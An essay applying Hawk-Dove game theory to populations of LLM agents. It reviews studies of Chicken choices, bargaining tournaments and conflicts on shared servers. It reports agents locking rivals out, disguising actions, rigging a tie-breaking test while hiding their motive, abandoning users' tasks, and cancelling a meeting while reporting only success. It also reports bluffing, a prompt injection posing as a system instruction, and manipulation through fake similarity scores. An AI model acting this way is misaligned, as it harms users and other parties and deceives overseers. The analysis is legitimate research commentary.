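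The payoffs differ between scenarios, so these results can't be compared with a single stable share of Hawks. On average, the 15 models escalated in at most 17% of their choices. Because the stable share is V/C, a 17% share would be stable only if the harm from losing a fight (C) were about six times the value of what was at stake (V).

Cobben and colleagues reconstructed pairings between different developers' models by combining one model's answer with another's, rather than running live matches. This is legitimate here because the prompt contained no information about the opponent. The peaceful models reached the highest combined payoff less often in these pairings than against themselves, by 8 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Opus. Qwen3 8B reached it 19 percentage points more often, because its new opponents usually yielded.

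Mixed pairings should also contain fewer clashes, because in self-play an aggressive model always meets another aggressive model. If different models met at random and chose independently, they would clash in at most about 3% of encounters, based on the rates in the table. The true figure would be higher if many models tended to escalate in the same scenarios.

The benchmark also included 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, and models' behavior in one game poorly predicted their behavior in the other. With DeepSeek V3.2, both sides yielded in 93% of Chicken scenarios but cooperated in only 8% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 95% and 18%. A self-interested model would do the same, because the best reply to an aggressor is to yield in Chicken but to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

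### When a model expects its opponent to yield

Cobben and colleagues also tested six of the models with an added paragraph about the other side's intentions. In one version, the other side had sent a private message saying that it would swerve. In another, a binding contract with heavy penalties committed it to swerving. Both additions were meant to help the two sides reach a good outcome, but crashes rose from 6% to 26% with the message and to 38% with the contract.

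The crashes are an artefact of giving both sides the same assurance about each other. A real contract that bound one side to swerve would have prevented a collision. The choices still show how models act when assured that they are facing a Dove. With the contract, they must have gone straight in at least 38% of choices, and in about 62% if the two sides' answers were independent. They also escalated more when the promise was more credible.

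A model can behave as a Dove towards strangers and as a Hawk towards an opponent that it knows will yield. A largely peaceful population therefore offers less protection than it seems to. If buyers' agents learned that one developer's model always gives way, some of them might start to exploit it without being retrained. An agent that announces that it is willing to yield could be exploited in the same way.

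Changes in presentation had less effect on Chicken than on the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Cobben and colleagues replaced the stories with a payoff table and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", the rate at which pairs reached the highest combined payoff fell by 47 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma but rose by 2 in Chicken. Without the stories, Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma to never cooperating, but it continued to yield in Chicken, where yielding also makes sense as self-protection.

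The average was stable, but two models shifted sharply. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the most aggressive models in the stories, almost always yielded when it saw only numbers. Llama 3.2 3B shifted the other way, and about three-quarters of its pairs crashed. Its results in the other games suggest that it chose the same label every time. It coordinated perfectly when the goal was to match labels, and it failed every time in a game where one action was plainly best for everyone. A small model's high crash rate may therefore reflect a habit of picking one option rather than a tendency to escalate.

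### A pool with too many Hawks

Mammadli and colleagues, whose Granite results show how much one company's models can differ, matched ten different models against each other, and each pairing played 300 single rounds of Chicken. Scores range from 0 for a crash, the worst outcome, to 100 for daring while the opponent swerves, the best.

| Model | Average score in Chicken |
|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 |
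| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 86.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 24B | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 |

The model that dared in 96% of rounds came last, and the two that never dared came first. If Hawks earn less than Doves, there are too many Hawks for the mix to be stable. The scores are also enough to estimate the excess of Hawks without knowing the payoffs for the other two outcomes.

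A model that always dares scores 100 when its opponent swerves and 0 when its opponent dares, so its average equals the percentage of opponents that swerved. Granite 8B dared almost every time and averaged 69.6, so roughly 70% of its opponents must have swerved and 30% dared. Including Granite 8B's own choices, dares made up about 37% of choices in the whole pool.

Granite 3B, which never dared, averaged 87.5. A Dove's average can only rise as Hawks become rarer, so at any lower share of Hawks a Dove would average at least 87.5. A Hawk could match that only if at least 87.5% of its opponents swerved. The stable share of Hawks is therefore at most 12.5%, about a third of the share in the pool.

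By these estimates, if models dared 37% of the time and chose independently, about 12% to 14% of encounters between different models ended in a crash, compared with less than 2% at the stable mix. Granite 8B crashed in about 29% of its rounds.

The researchers assembled the pool and nothing had yet selected among its members, so the surplus of Hawks doesn't contradict the theory. The theory predicts that anyone who chooses between these models by results will move towards the ones that yield. Mammadli and colleagues' selection programs, which weighed winnings and running costs equally, offer a partial test. Each program played 300 rounds against each of a series of fixed but unidentified opponents.

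The most successful program used Thompson sampling to choose which model would play. This method estimates each model's score and the uncertainty of that score, draws a random value from each estimate, and picks the model with the highest draw. Models with uncertain scores therefore get an occasional trial, and models with poor records gradually drop out. In Chicken, the program's winnings averaged 87.4, about the same as those of the models that never dared, although the sets of opponents differed slightly.

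| How the model was chosen | Winnings | Winnings and cost combined |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for each known opponent | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| Matching the game's history to learned profiles of the models | 87.8 | 84.3 |
| Estimates corrected for how often each model was tried | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Asking Llama 3.3 70B to choose | 80.6 | 61.0 |

Using Mistral-Nemo 12B in every round would have earned a combined score of 91.9, higher than any of the learning programs. Asking a language model to choose worked worst, even though it was given the rules, the prices and the results of earlier rounds. The programs that did well in Chicken avoided crashes, and a market of users who compare results might do the same. But each program faced each opponent in only one run, and the opponents did not adapt. Mammadli and colleagues had learning programs play each other only in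 a game about setting production quantities, so the experiment doesn't show whether two adapting buyers of models would settle at the stable mix in Chicken.

### Telling models how alike they are

Agents from different developers may have some idea of how similar their opponent is to themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information changes their choices. The prompt stated that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to the model's own, from 0% to 100%. The models tested in Chicken were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models gave a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers per condition.

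In a crash, each side lost 10 points. If only one side went straight, it gained 1 point and the other lost 1, and if both swerved, both scored 0. Adding 1 to every payoff turns this into the Hawk-Dove table with V = 2 and C = 20. The stable share of Hawks is therefore 10%, and 1% of encounters would end in a crash.

Without any mention of similarity, the models mostly gave the equilibrium answer, going straight with a probability of 10%. Once the prompt included a similarity score, they usually swerved with certainty. There were three exceptions:

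- Claude went straight 10% to 30% of the time at scores below 80%.
- Gemini went straight 30% of the time at a score of 0%.
- Gemma always went straight at a score of 0%.

Kundu and colleagues report that the reasoning behind the exceptions was that a completely different opponent won't choose the same action, so going straight carries no risk of a crash. This fits Gemini and Gemma, which departed from the others only at 0%. It is less clear why it would lead Claude to go straight at 50% or 70%. Claude's behaviour looks more like a failure to move away from the equilibrium mixture, with a somewhat higher rate of going straight.

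The argument rests on a misreading of what a score of zero implies. Two unrelated decision-makers don't reliably do the opposite of each other; their choices are simply independent. Kundu and colleagues' own model of similarity makes this explicit by treating the score, written here as a fraction b, as the chance that the opponent would make the same change of plan. Applied to these payoffs, it gives a probability of going straight of

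(1 − b) / (10(1 + b))

The prediction is 10% when b is 0, about 3% when b is 0.5, and 0% when b is 1. Always swerving at middling scores is close to this prediction, but Gemma's choice at zero is far from it.

The mistake would matter most if both agents made it. Two Gemma agents that each believed the other was completely different from itself would crash in every encounter, while two Gemini agents with the same belief would crash in 9%. Gemma would crash with Claude in 10% to 30% of encounters. Gemma would take the prize nearly every time against GPT or DeepSeek, which almost always swerved.

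An actual measurement would seldom give agents from different developers a similarity score of zero, however. When Kundu and colleagues compared the five models' answers on tests of morality, personality and decision theory, similarity was at least 62%. It fell well below that only when they measured agreement on a set of very hard academic questions. The models also rated one another as highly similar when they read each other's reasoning. The greater danger is an agent that concludes from a rival's brand name alone that the rival must think differently in every respect.

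Most of the models swerved at any similarity score above zero, so an opponent could exploit them by falsely claiming to be 50% similar and then going straight. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma games, Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents.

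### From game choices to default dispositions

The 10% answer in the last experiment is also a reason to doubt how much such games reveal about how models behave by default. It is the textbook solution, so a model that calculates it shows that it can solve the game. The same model might behave quite differently when a shop's booking page rejects its request for the third time and there is nothing like a payoff table on the screen. In a separate test by Cobben and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash identified the type of game behind a scenario more than 96% of the time.

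A model can recognise a game of Chicken without suspecting that it is being tested. Another model reviewed the reasoning of ten models in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios and found signs that they knew they were being evaluated in only 1 of 478 cases. This makes it less likely that the models yielded to look good in a test, though the review could only catch suspicions they wrote down. A more serious limitation is that the models advised a human decision-maker. They didn't act for a user, see the consequences or get to choose again.

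Like Granite models, GPT-5 models differ in disposition. Both sides yielded in 92% of GPT-5 Mini's scenarios and 59% of GPT-5 Nano's, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, from rival developers, both had a rate of 97%. In Mammadli and colleagues' pool, the three Granite models' scores span 18 points, while the family averages span 11. To predict clashes, a shop would need to know which version of a model each agent ran on.

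Behavior also changes between versions of a developer's models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers. Sixteen of the models played each other directly, so this is some of the broadest evidence from cross-play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and other cooperation games, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. Risk-taking varied much less, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index where 1 would mean always choosing the risky action. The index can't serve as a clash rate because it combines two versions of Chicken with two games about communication. If it measured daring in Chicken alone, two models at 0.09 would crash in less than 1% of rounds.

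Models can be far more aggressive in longer conflicts than when they make a single choice. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in simulated nuclear crises and scored their actions on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was around 850 in both. Yet GPT-5.2 and two Claude models were among the models that yielded most reliably in Cobben and colleagues' one-off scenarios.

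A household might add such a deadline to a shopping request without meaning to change how its agent treats others. The crises also allowed responses between attack and surrender. When models de-escalated, they became less aggressive but did not accommodate the other side. In a game that offers only "dare" and "swerve", this partial retreat would look the same as giving up the prize.

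## What bargaining tournaments show about mixed populations

In most commercial disputes, unlike in Chicken, each side can give up part of the prize. Two agents haggling over a price can each concede a little, hold out for more or walk away. Several research groups have run tournaments between such agents, and some of these tournaments matched models from different developers. In one tournament, a rigid bargainer did best against one particular model but did badly in a mixed population. Recent models rarely fail to reach a deal with each other, but they can take so long that the deal loses much of its value.

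### Impasse as a clash

A negotiation that ends without a deal is like a clash, because both sides held out and lost what a deal would have given them. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. A tough agent demands 80 and never lowers its demand. A soft agent accepts whatever it can get, which is 20 from a tough agent and 50 from another soft one. Two tough agents never agree, so both get nothing.

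Subtracting 20 from every payoff turns this bargaining game into the Hawk-Dove table with V = 60 and C = 100. If agents meet at random and have no fixed roles, the stable mix is 60% tough agents, and 36% of negotiations end in impasse.

| Tough agents demand | Tough agents at the stable mix | Negotiations ending in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% |
| 80 | 60% | 36% |
| 90 | 80% | 64% |

Tough agents become more common when they demand more, because anyone who yields to them gets less. When a tough agent offers only 10, a soft agent loses little by becoming tough itself.

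Having other trading partners has a similar effect. If each side could get 10 from another trader after an impasse, it would lose less by holding out, and the stable share of tough agents would rise from 60% to 75% at a demand of 80. A shopping agent with many sellers therefore risks less by being stubborn than one with a single supplier.

### From a tournament to a population

An agent's tournament score depends on which other agents entered, so the winner would not necessarily last in a market. Adding a firm agent that refuses anything below 40 illustrates this. It deadlocks with tough agents, gets 55 from soft ones and splits evenly with other firm agents. Each cell shows what the agent on the left earns.

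| | Tough | Soft | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| **Soft** | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| **Firm** | 0 | 55 | 50 |

If the three types are equally common, the tough agent comes last with an average of about 27, behind the firm agent's 35 and the soft agent's 38. If 80% of opponents are soft and 10% are of each other type, the tough agent comes first with an average of 64.

Empirical meta-game analysis looks for the mixes that could persist, whatever the proportions in the original tournament. It has three steps:

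1. Researchers match every agent with every other agent and with copies of itself, over many negotiations. They treat each agent as a single strategy, however much its behaviour varies from one negotiation to the next.
2. They enter the average payoffs in a table like the one above.
3. They look for an equilibrium of that table, meaning a mix in which all the agents present earn the same and no other agent in the table would earn more.

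Regret measures how far an agent falls short at such an equilibrium. Write U(i, m) for agent i's average payoff against the mix m. Then

regret of i = (highest U(k, m) for any agent k in the table) − U(i, m)

Agents in the equilibrium mix have zero regret. An agent with positive regret earns less than they do, so selection removes it if it is rare.

Equilibrium is a weaker condition than an ESS, because a population at equilibrium need not return to it after a disturbance. Like an ESS, an equilibrium holds only against the agents in the table. For example, a Bully would earn 2.4 against the basic mix of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, twice what the residents earn. Researchers who study only language models may miss a simple program that would exploit all of those models.

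### A rigid bargainer among language models

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applied this method to nine agents built on language models. Pairs of agents negotiated how to divide a set of items that each valued differently. Such a division is rarely a pure contest, since one agent may care most about the items that the other would willingly give up. The paper calls the agents "meta-strategies" because each received a prompt describing the scenario and worked out its own way of negotiating.

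The researchers also added baseline strategies, including a rigid one called "tough". It was the best response to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, meaning that no other agent in the table scored higher against that model. But its regret at equilibrium was close to 50, meaning that it earned about 50 points less against the equilibrium mix than the agents in that mix did.

The three invented types show how both results can hold at once. Against soft agents alone, the tough agent earns 80, more than any alternative. A population of firm agents is an equilibrium in which residents earn 50 and a tough agent would earn nothing, so its regret is 50. The payoffs that Smithline and colleagues measured come from richer negotiations, but by the same logic, being the best reply to one resident helps only to the extent that this resident is common.

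Firm agents protect soft ones much as Retaliators protect Doves. A rare tough agent gains 30 by exploiting a soft opponent but forgoes 45 against a firm one, so it does worse than the others once firm agents make up more than 30/(30 + 45), or 40%, of an otherwise soft population. The corresponding threshold for a Bully in the basic game is 50%.

The outcome also depends on the starting population. The mix of 60% tough and 40% soft agents remains an equilibrium when firm agents are added to the table, because a firm agent would average only 22 there, while the agents already there average 32. A population that starts almost entirely soft ends up at this mix if a few tough and firm agents enter together, since the tough ones spread much faster. High regret at one equilibrium is therefore good evidence that an exploiter fails in that population, but a market full of accommodating agents could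 still end up with many exploiters.

### Cycles between developers

Smithline and colleagues found a cycle among the language models, in which the best reply to one developer's agents was another developer's. Google's Gemini did best against Anthropic's agents, and OpenAI's did best against Gemini. A user choosing an agent would therefore need to know which agents it was likely to bargain with. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so this particular order is unlikely to hold today. Cycles could still arise between current models, and cycles change which mixes of agents are stable.

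Suppose agent B exploits A, C exploits B, and A exploits C. If everyone uses A, B spreads. C can then spread by exploiting B, and A can return by exploiting C. A population using only one of these agents is therefore unstable, but a mix of all three may be stable.

Suppose each agent earns m against its own copies. When two different agents meet, the exploiter earns m + w and its victim earns m − l. If each of the three agents makes up a third of the population, all three have the same average payoff. Stability when A becomes slightly more common by chance therefore depends on the tie-breaking condition for an ESS, which requires the residents to earn more against A than A earns against itself. The residents average m + (w − l)/3 against A, while A earns m against itself. The mix is therefore stable if w is greater than l, that is, if two different agents earn more in total than two copies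 of the same agent.

Suppose two copies of the same agent often deadlock and average 45 each, while a mixed pair always reaches a deal that gives the exploiter 60 and its victim 40. The exploiter earns 15 more than it would against a copy (w), and the victim earns 5 less (l). Because w is larger than l, the population returns to the equal mix after a disturbance. If copies instead earn 50 each and mixed pairs waste time fighting, so that the exploiter gets 55 and the victim 35, then w is 5 and l is 15, and the swings in the agents' shares grow until one agent after another almost disappears. When w and l are equal, the shares keep cycling, and the swings neither shrink nor grow.

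In a real market, a model whose share falls close to zero may not recover, since users cannot copy an agent that its developer has withdrawn. A widening cycle could therefore leave only one or two models, and which ones survive would depend on when the others dropped out. The rate of impasse would also change over the cycle, so a single measurement could be far from the long-run average.

Some rankings cannot show cycles. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on bargaining exercises for business students, gave each model one skill score and used the difference between two models' scores to predict how they would divide the gains. It also adjusted for who spoke first and for advantages built into each role. Under such a model, if B outperforms A and C outperforms B, then C must outperform A. A leaderboard of this kind is useful for choosing a good negotiator to face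 unknown opponents, but it could not show Smithline and colleagues' cycle.

### What copies earn from each other

The benchmark is more informative about how well a population of identical agents would do. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept 13 that passed their screening tests. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds, and each side had private priorities and a fallback if they reached no deal. In one exercise, an employer and a candidate bargained over several terms of a job offer, so both could gain if each gave way on terms it cared less about in return for terms it cared more about.

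The next table shows the total value that two copies of the same model created, on a normalised scale. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874. The right-hand column shows the results with added software that tracks the other side's likely preferences and plans each round.

| Model | On its own | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
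| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Half of each figure is what an agent averages against its own copies if it plays both roles equally often, and a newcomer must average more than that against those copies to invade. The threshold is 0.48 per negotiation among copies of GPT-5 and 0.40 among copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The planning software raises the second threshold to about 0.45, so a company that deploys Claude could make a population of its agents harder to invade without retraining the model. Being good at finding joint gains does not by itself protect residents, because an exploiter may be able to take most of the larger total.

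An agent can do so through deception, by exaggerating its alternatives so that its threat to walk away seems more credible. Zhu and colleagues found lies in about 40% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's Grok models had much lower rates. Yet Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the most reckless models in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios. A model's readiness to escalate therefore seems to be separate from its readiness to bluff, and a test of one may miss the other.

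### Warmth, dominance and ruthless agents

The largest tournament, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), varied agents' instructions. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 different agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise. The exercises were the sale of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and a rental contract and an employment contract, where both sides could gain by trading concessions.

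Vaccaro and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's interests, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. The scales were separate, so an agent could be both warm and dominant. The researchers then estimated how each trait was related to the results.

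| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | Fewer |
| Value claimed in the chair sale, counting impasses | More | More |
| Value claimed in the chair sale, deals only | No clear gain | More |
| Points earned in the contract exercises, counting impasses | More | No clear effect |
| Points earned in the contract exercises, deals only | Fewer | More |
| Total value created in the contract exercises, counting impasses | More | No clear effect |

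Warm agents did well mainly because they avoided impasses. In completed contracts alone, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and their advantage in creating value disappeared. This could partly be a selection effect. A warm agent may close difficult negotiations on poor terms where a cold agent would have walked away, and those deals lower its average.

As theory predicts for Hawks, dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but reached fewer deals. Their conversations also ran longer, and longer conversations were more likely to end in impasse.

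The chair sale suggests that aggression was below its stable level in this population. At a stable mix, aggressive and yielding agents earn the same, so dominance should not affect earnings. In the chair sale, dominant agents claimed more value even after the researchers counted the deals those agents failed to close. If users had copied the highest earners, dominance would have spread. In the contract exercises, dominance had no clear effect on total points, which is closer to what a stable mix would produce.

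The scoring may explain why the entrants were not more aggressive. Each agent's ranking depended partly on how satisfied its opponents were, so entrants had a reason to hold back. A household that wants a cheap chair has less reason to care whether the seller is satisfied, at least if it doesn't expect to deal with that seller again.

Very aggressive agents still did badly. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away without a deal, so it struggled to claim value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left its opponents satisfied. Since an agent can be friendly while trying to claim as much as it can,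 friendliness is poor evidence that it is a Dove.

Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", exploited its opponents without threatening an impasse. It sent what looked like a system instruction, which asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening position to its final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. If the opponent complied, Inject+Voss knew how far it could push. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction.

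An exploiter that tries this trick, fails and then bargains normally may lose almost nothing, so nearly all its opponents would have to resist the trick to drive it out of the population. Penalising the attempt, or training models to ignore such instructions, would work better than relying on a few wary opponents.

The competition measured the effects of prompts, so it cannot show which developers' agents are warm or dominant by default. Its negotiations were also one-off. In repeated dealings, an exploited agent could remember its opponent and refuse to trade.

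### How often newer models fail to agree

Newer models seldom reach an impasse with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The agents failed to agree in 1.1% of cases.

| Who negotiated | What they negotiated | Ended without a deal |
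|---|---|---|
| Models from three developers | Supply contract | 1.1% |
| Business students and models | Sale of a property | 7.9% |
| Business students and models | Job offer | 7.3% |

The student figures in Zhu and colleagues' study come from seven impasses in 89 completed sessions and four in 55, so the difference between them means little. The higher rate with people could reflect the exercises, the students or the models. Zhu and colleagues had also screened their models by requiring each to reach an acceptable agreement with a copy of itself in the job exercise, which would have removed the models most likely to deadlock.

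In the simple model with tough and soft agents, an impasse rate of 1.1% would mean that about one agent in ten was tough. That share would be stable if tough agents asked for only about 55 out of 100. Either the models rarely make extreme demands, or they make them and back down before the negotiation fails.

The time they took points towards the second explanation. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for fully rational negotiators with the same information. Their deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay, but delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how patient the two sides were. By holding out, these agents therefore lost far more from agreeing slowly than from failing to agree.

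Delay is a milder form of clash, in which both sides keep pressing until one gives way, and the lost time hurts both. Counting only failed negotiations would miss nearly all of this harm. Some of the extra rounds may not have come from aggression, though, since an agent can also be slow because it is cautious or bad at judging what the other side will accept.

Aggressive bargaining can also succeed when rejection does little harm. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models, 216 people and custom-built Bayesian agents, which used statistics to choose their proposals, in a multiplayer trading game. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that were frequently rejected, yet they earned the most. The language models tended to make cautious offers that conceded more. A trader who can make another proposal after a refusal loses only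 time, whereas the ruthless agent in the MIT competition failed because its opponents left for good.

### Who gains from whom

In the supply-contract negotiations, a model's developer was a better predictor of which side would gain than the model's rank in general capability. This is direct evidence that agents from different developers can have lasting advantages over each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also found that these advantages changed when agents could exchange only numbers, and that the effect varied by developer, so some of a model's bargaining strength must come from how it argues.

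Capability matters more in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. More capable models created more joint value but also took more from weaker opponents. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. This result is compatible with the previous one if differences between developers matter most among models of similar strength and capability matters most when the gap is wide. An old or cheap model could then be easy to exploit even if its developer's best model is not. Capability gaps had less effect in treaty negotiations than in games about dividing items or setting a shared budget.

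Users can change the balance as well. The supply-contract study separated the real cost of delay from the patience that agents were prompted to show. Prompted patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. A company could therefore make its agent hold out longer without changing models, although the best level of prompted patience differed between buyers and sellers and from model to model. If rival companies all told their agents to be patient, the added delay could cost them more than any of them gained.

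By contrast, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the sequel to its marketplace experiment Project Deal, found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Agents traded books on behalf of Anthropic employees, and the company then reran the trading with different models and instructions. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the experiment did not test differences between developers. The studies also varied different kinds of instructions, and telling an agent how long to hold out may matter more than most other advice.

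Research at Yale may provide a broader comparison of current models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that the research matched five leading models against each other to find out which does best and why. The university's announcement did not name the models or the winner, so it adds nothing yet to the evidence on cycles or impasse.

Most of these tournaments assign opponents, whereas buyers in a real market can avoid sellers who bargain hard. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and buy from suppliers that followed scripted negotiating styles. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers, but that figure excludes the 10.9% of sessions that models opened mid-year and never returned to. The suppliers who conceded least made up 11.3% of honest suppliers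 but received only 4.8% of the money spent with honest suppliers, while each of the five easier types received at least 14%. A tough seller can thus lose business without any recorded impasse, which makes toughness less profitable than payoffs from assigned matches would suggest.

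## Attack, defence and sabotage on shared computer systems

An agent on a shared computer system can win by removing its rival, either by shutting down the rival's programs or by taking away its access. In a negotiation, by contrast, a stubborn agent can refuse a deal but can't stop the other side from trading elsewhere. Several experiments show language models removing rivals in this way, some far more readily than others. There is still little evidence about what happens when models from different developers meet on the same system.

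### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a staged conflict between copies of the same Claude model. Researchers told three copies to rewrite the same program on a shared server, one in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, so they could not all succeed. Each agent had full administrator rights and did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

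All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, much as a Retaliator can mistake an innocent action for an attack. They cut off one another's access, stopped one another's programs and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types.

| Outcome | How the episode ended | Hawk-Dove reading |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | A clash with a winner |
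| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | Yielding |
| Truce | All agents agreed to stand down or to settle another way | Sharing, or a convention about who yields |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours | A lasting clash |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some kind of ending within two hours.

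The 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 agents measures how their conflicts ended, not how often they fought. In some episodes that Anthropic counted as truces, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. A population could therefore have both a high truce rate and a high clash rate.

The payoffs may explain why every model escalated. Suppose an agent values finishing the job at V and cares about nothing else. It gets nothing if it yields, and also nothing if it fights and loses, because a lockout only takes away the job it would have given up by yielding. C, the harm from losing a fight, is therefore zero, and escalating is never worse than yielding. An agent has a reason to stop only if it also cares about other things, such as damage to the server or to the people using it. In its reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent weighed the harm of cutting off "real colleagues"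 against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

Anthropic suspects that a truce depends on agents considering what the others are trying to do, and being willing to stop and defer to a human when instructions conflict. Being skilled at carrying out tasks does not make an agent do either. The Mythos models were often quick to lock out their rivals, so their greater ability also made them more effective Hawks.

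### What the truces cost the users

Many truces looked responsible, with agents apologising, removing their malicious code, explaining the conflict in writing and asking for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the conflict themselves by testing which language gave the fastest program. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed the project to the Rust agent, giving up what their users had asked for.

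Such a contest works like the convention that the later arrival yields, because it settles who gives way without a fight. An agent can also influence such a convention in its own favour. The Rust agent proposed the test expecting to win, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to look as if it was choosing a convenient measure. If speed always decided these disputes, users who wanted Rust would regularly win them.

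*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that agents should not be able to negotiate over whether a user's job is done. It also notes that the researchers supplied both the contradictory instructions and the administrator rights, which rarely occur together in ordinary use. The experiment therefore shows how such conflicts unfold but provides little evidence of how common they are.

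Every agent in an episode also ran on the same model, so the results are not direct evidence about mixed populations. Extrapolating to those populations is hard because a truce needs every agent's agreement. If 20% of agents never accepted a truce and agents met at random in groups of three, a truce would be possible in only 51% of the groups.

Copies of one model may also clash more often than different models do, because they tend to make the same choice. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

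At the stable mix of the basic game with V = 4 and C = 10, two copies that always made the same choice would clash in 40% of encounters, compared with 16% if they chose independently, and their average payoff would be zero instead of 1.2.

### Taking a resource that is already in use

In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other developers' models on a simpler conflict, in which an agent needs something that another task already holds, such as memory, a locked file or a meeting room. They created 268 such cases and ran 17 models from six model families through three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

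An agent following the bourgeois strategy would leave the existing task alone, because the agent arrived second. The models deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57.1% of runs. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. One agent, asked to book a room for eight people, cancelled a team's regular meeting to free the room and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

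| Model | Harness | Deliberate interference | Own task done, existing task broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Claude Code | 38.7% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Code | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Code | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 43.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 65.9% | 54.7% |
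| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.3% | 53.8% |

The first column of percentages is the better measure of disposition, since the second also depends on whether the agent was competent enough to succeed. Claude Sonnet 5 interfered less than half as often as Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness. But two of OpenAI's models differed by 25 percentage points, and DeepSeek's model interfered about 8 points more often in Codex than in Claude Code. The GPT models ran only in Codex, so part of the difference between them and Claude Sonnet 5 may come from the harness.

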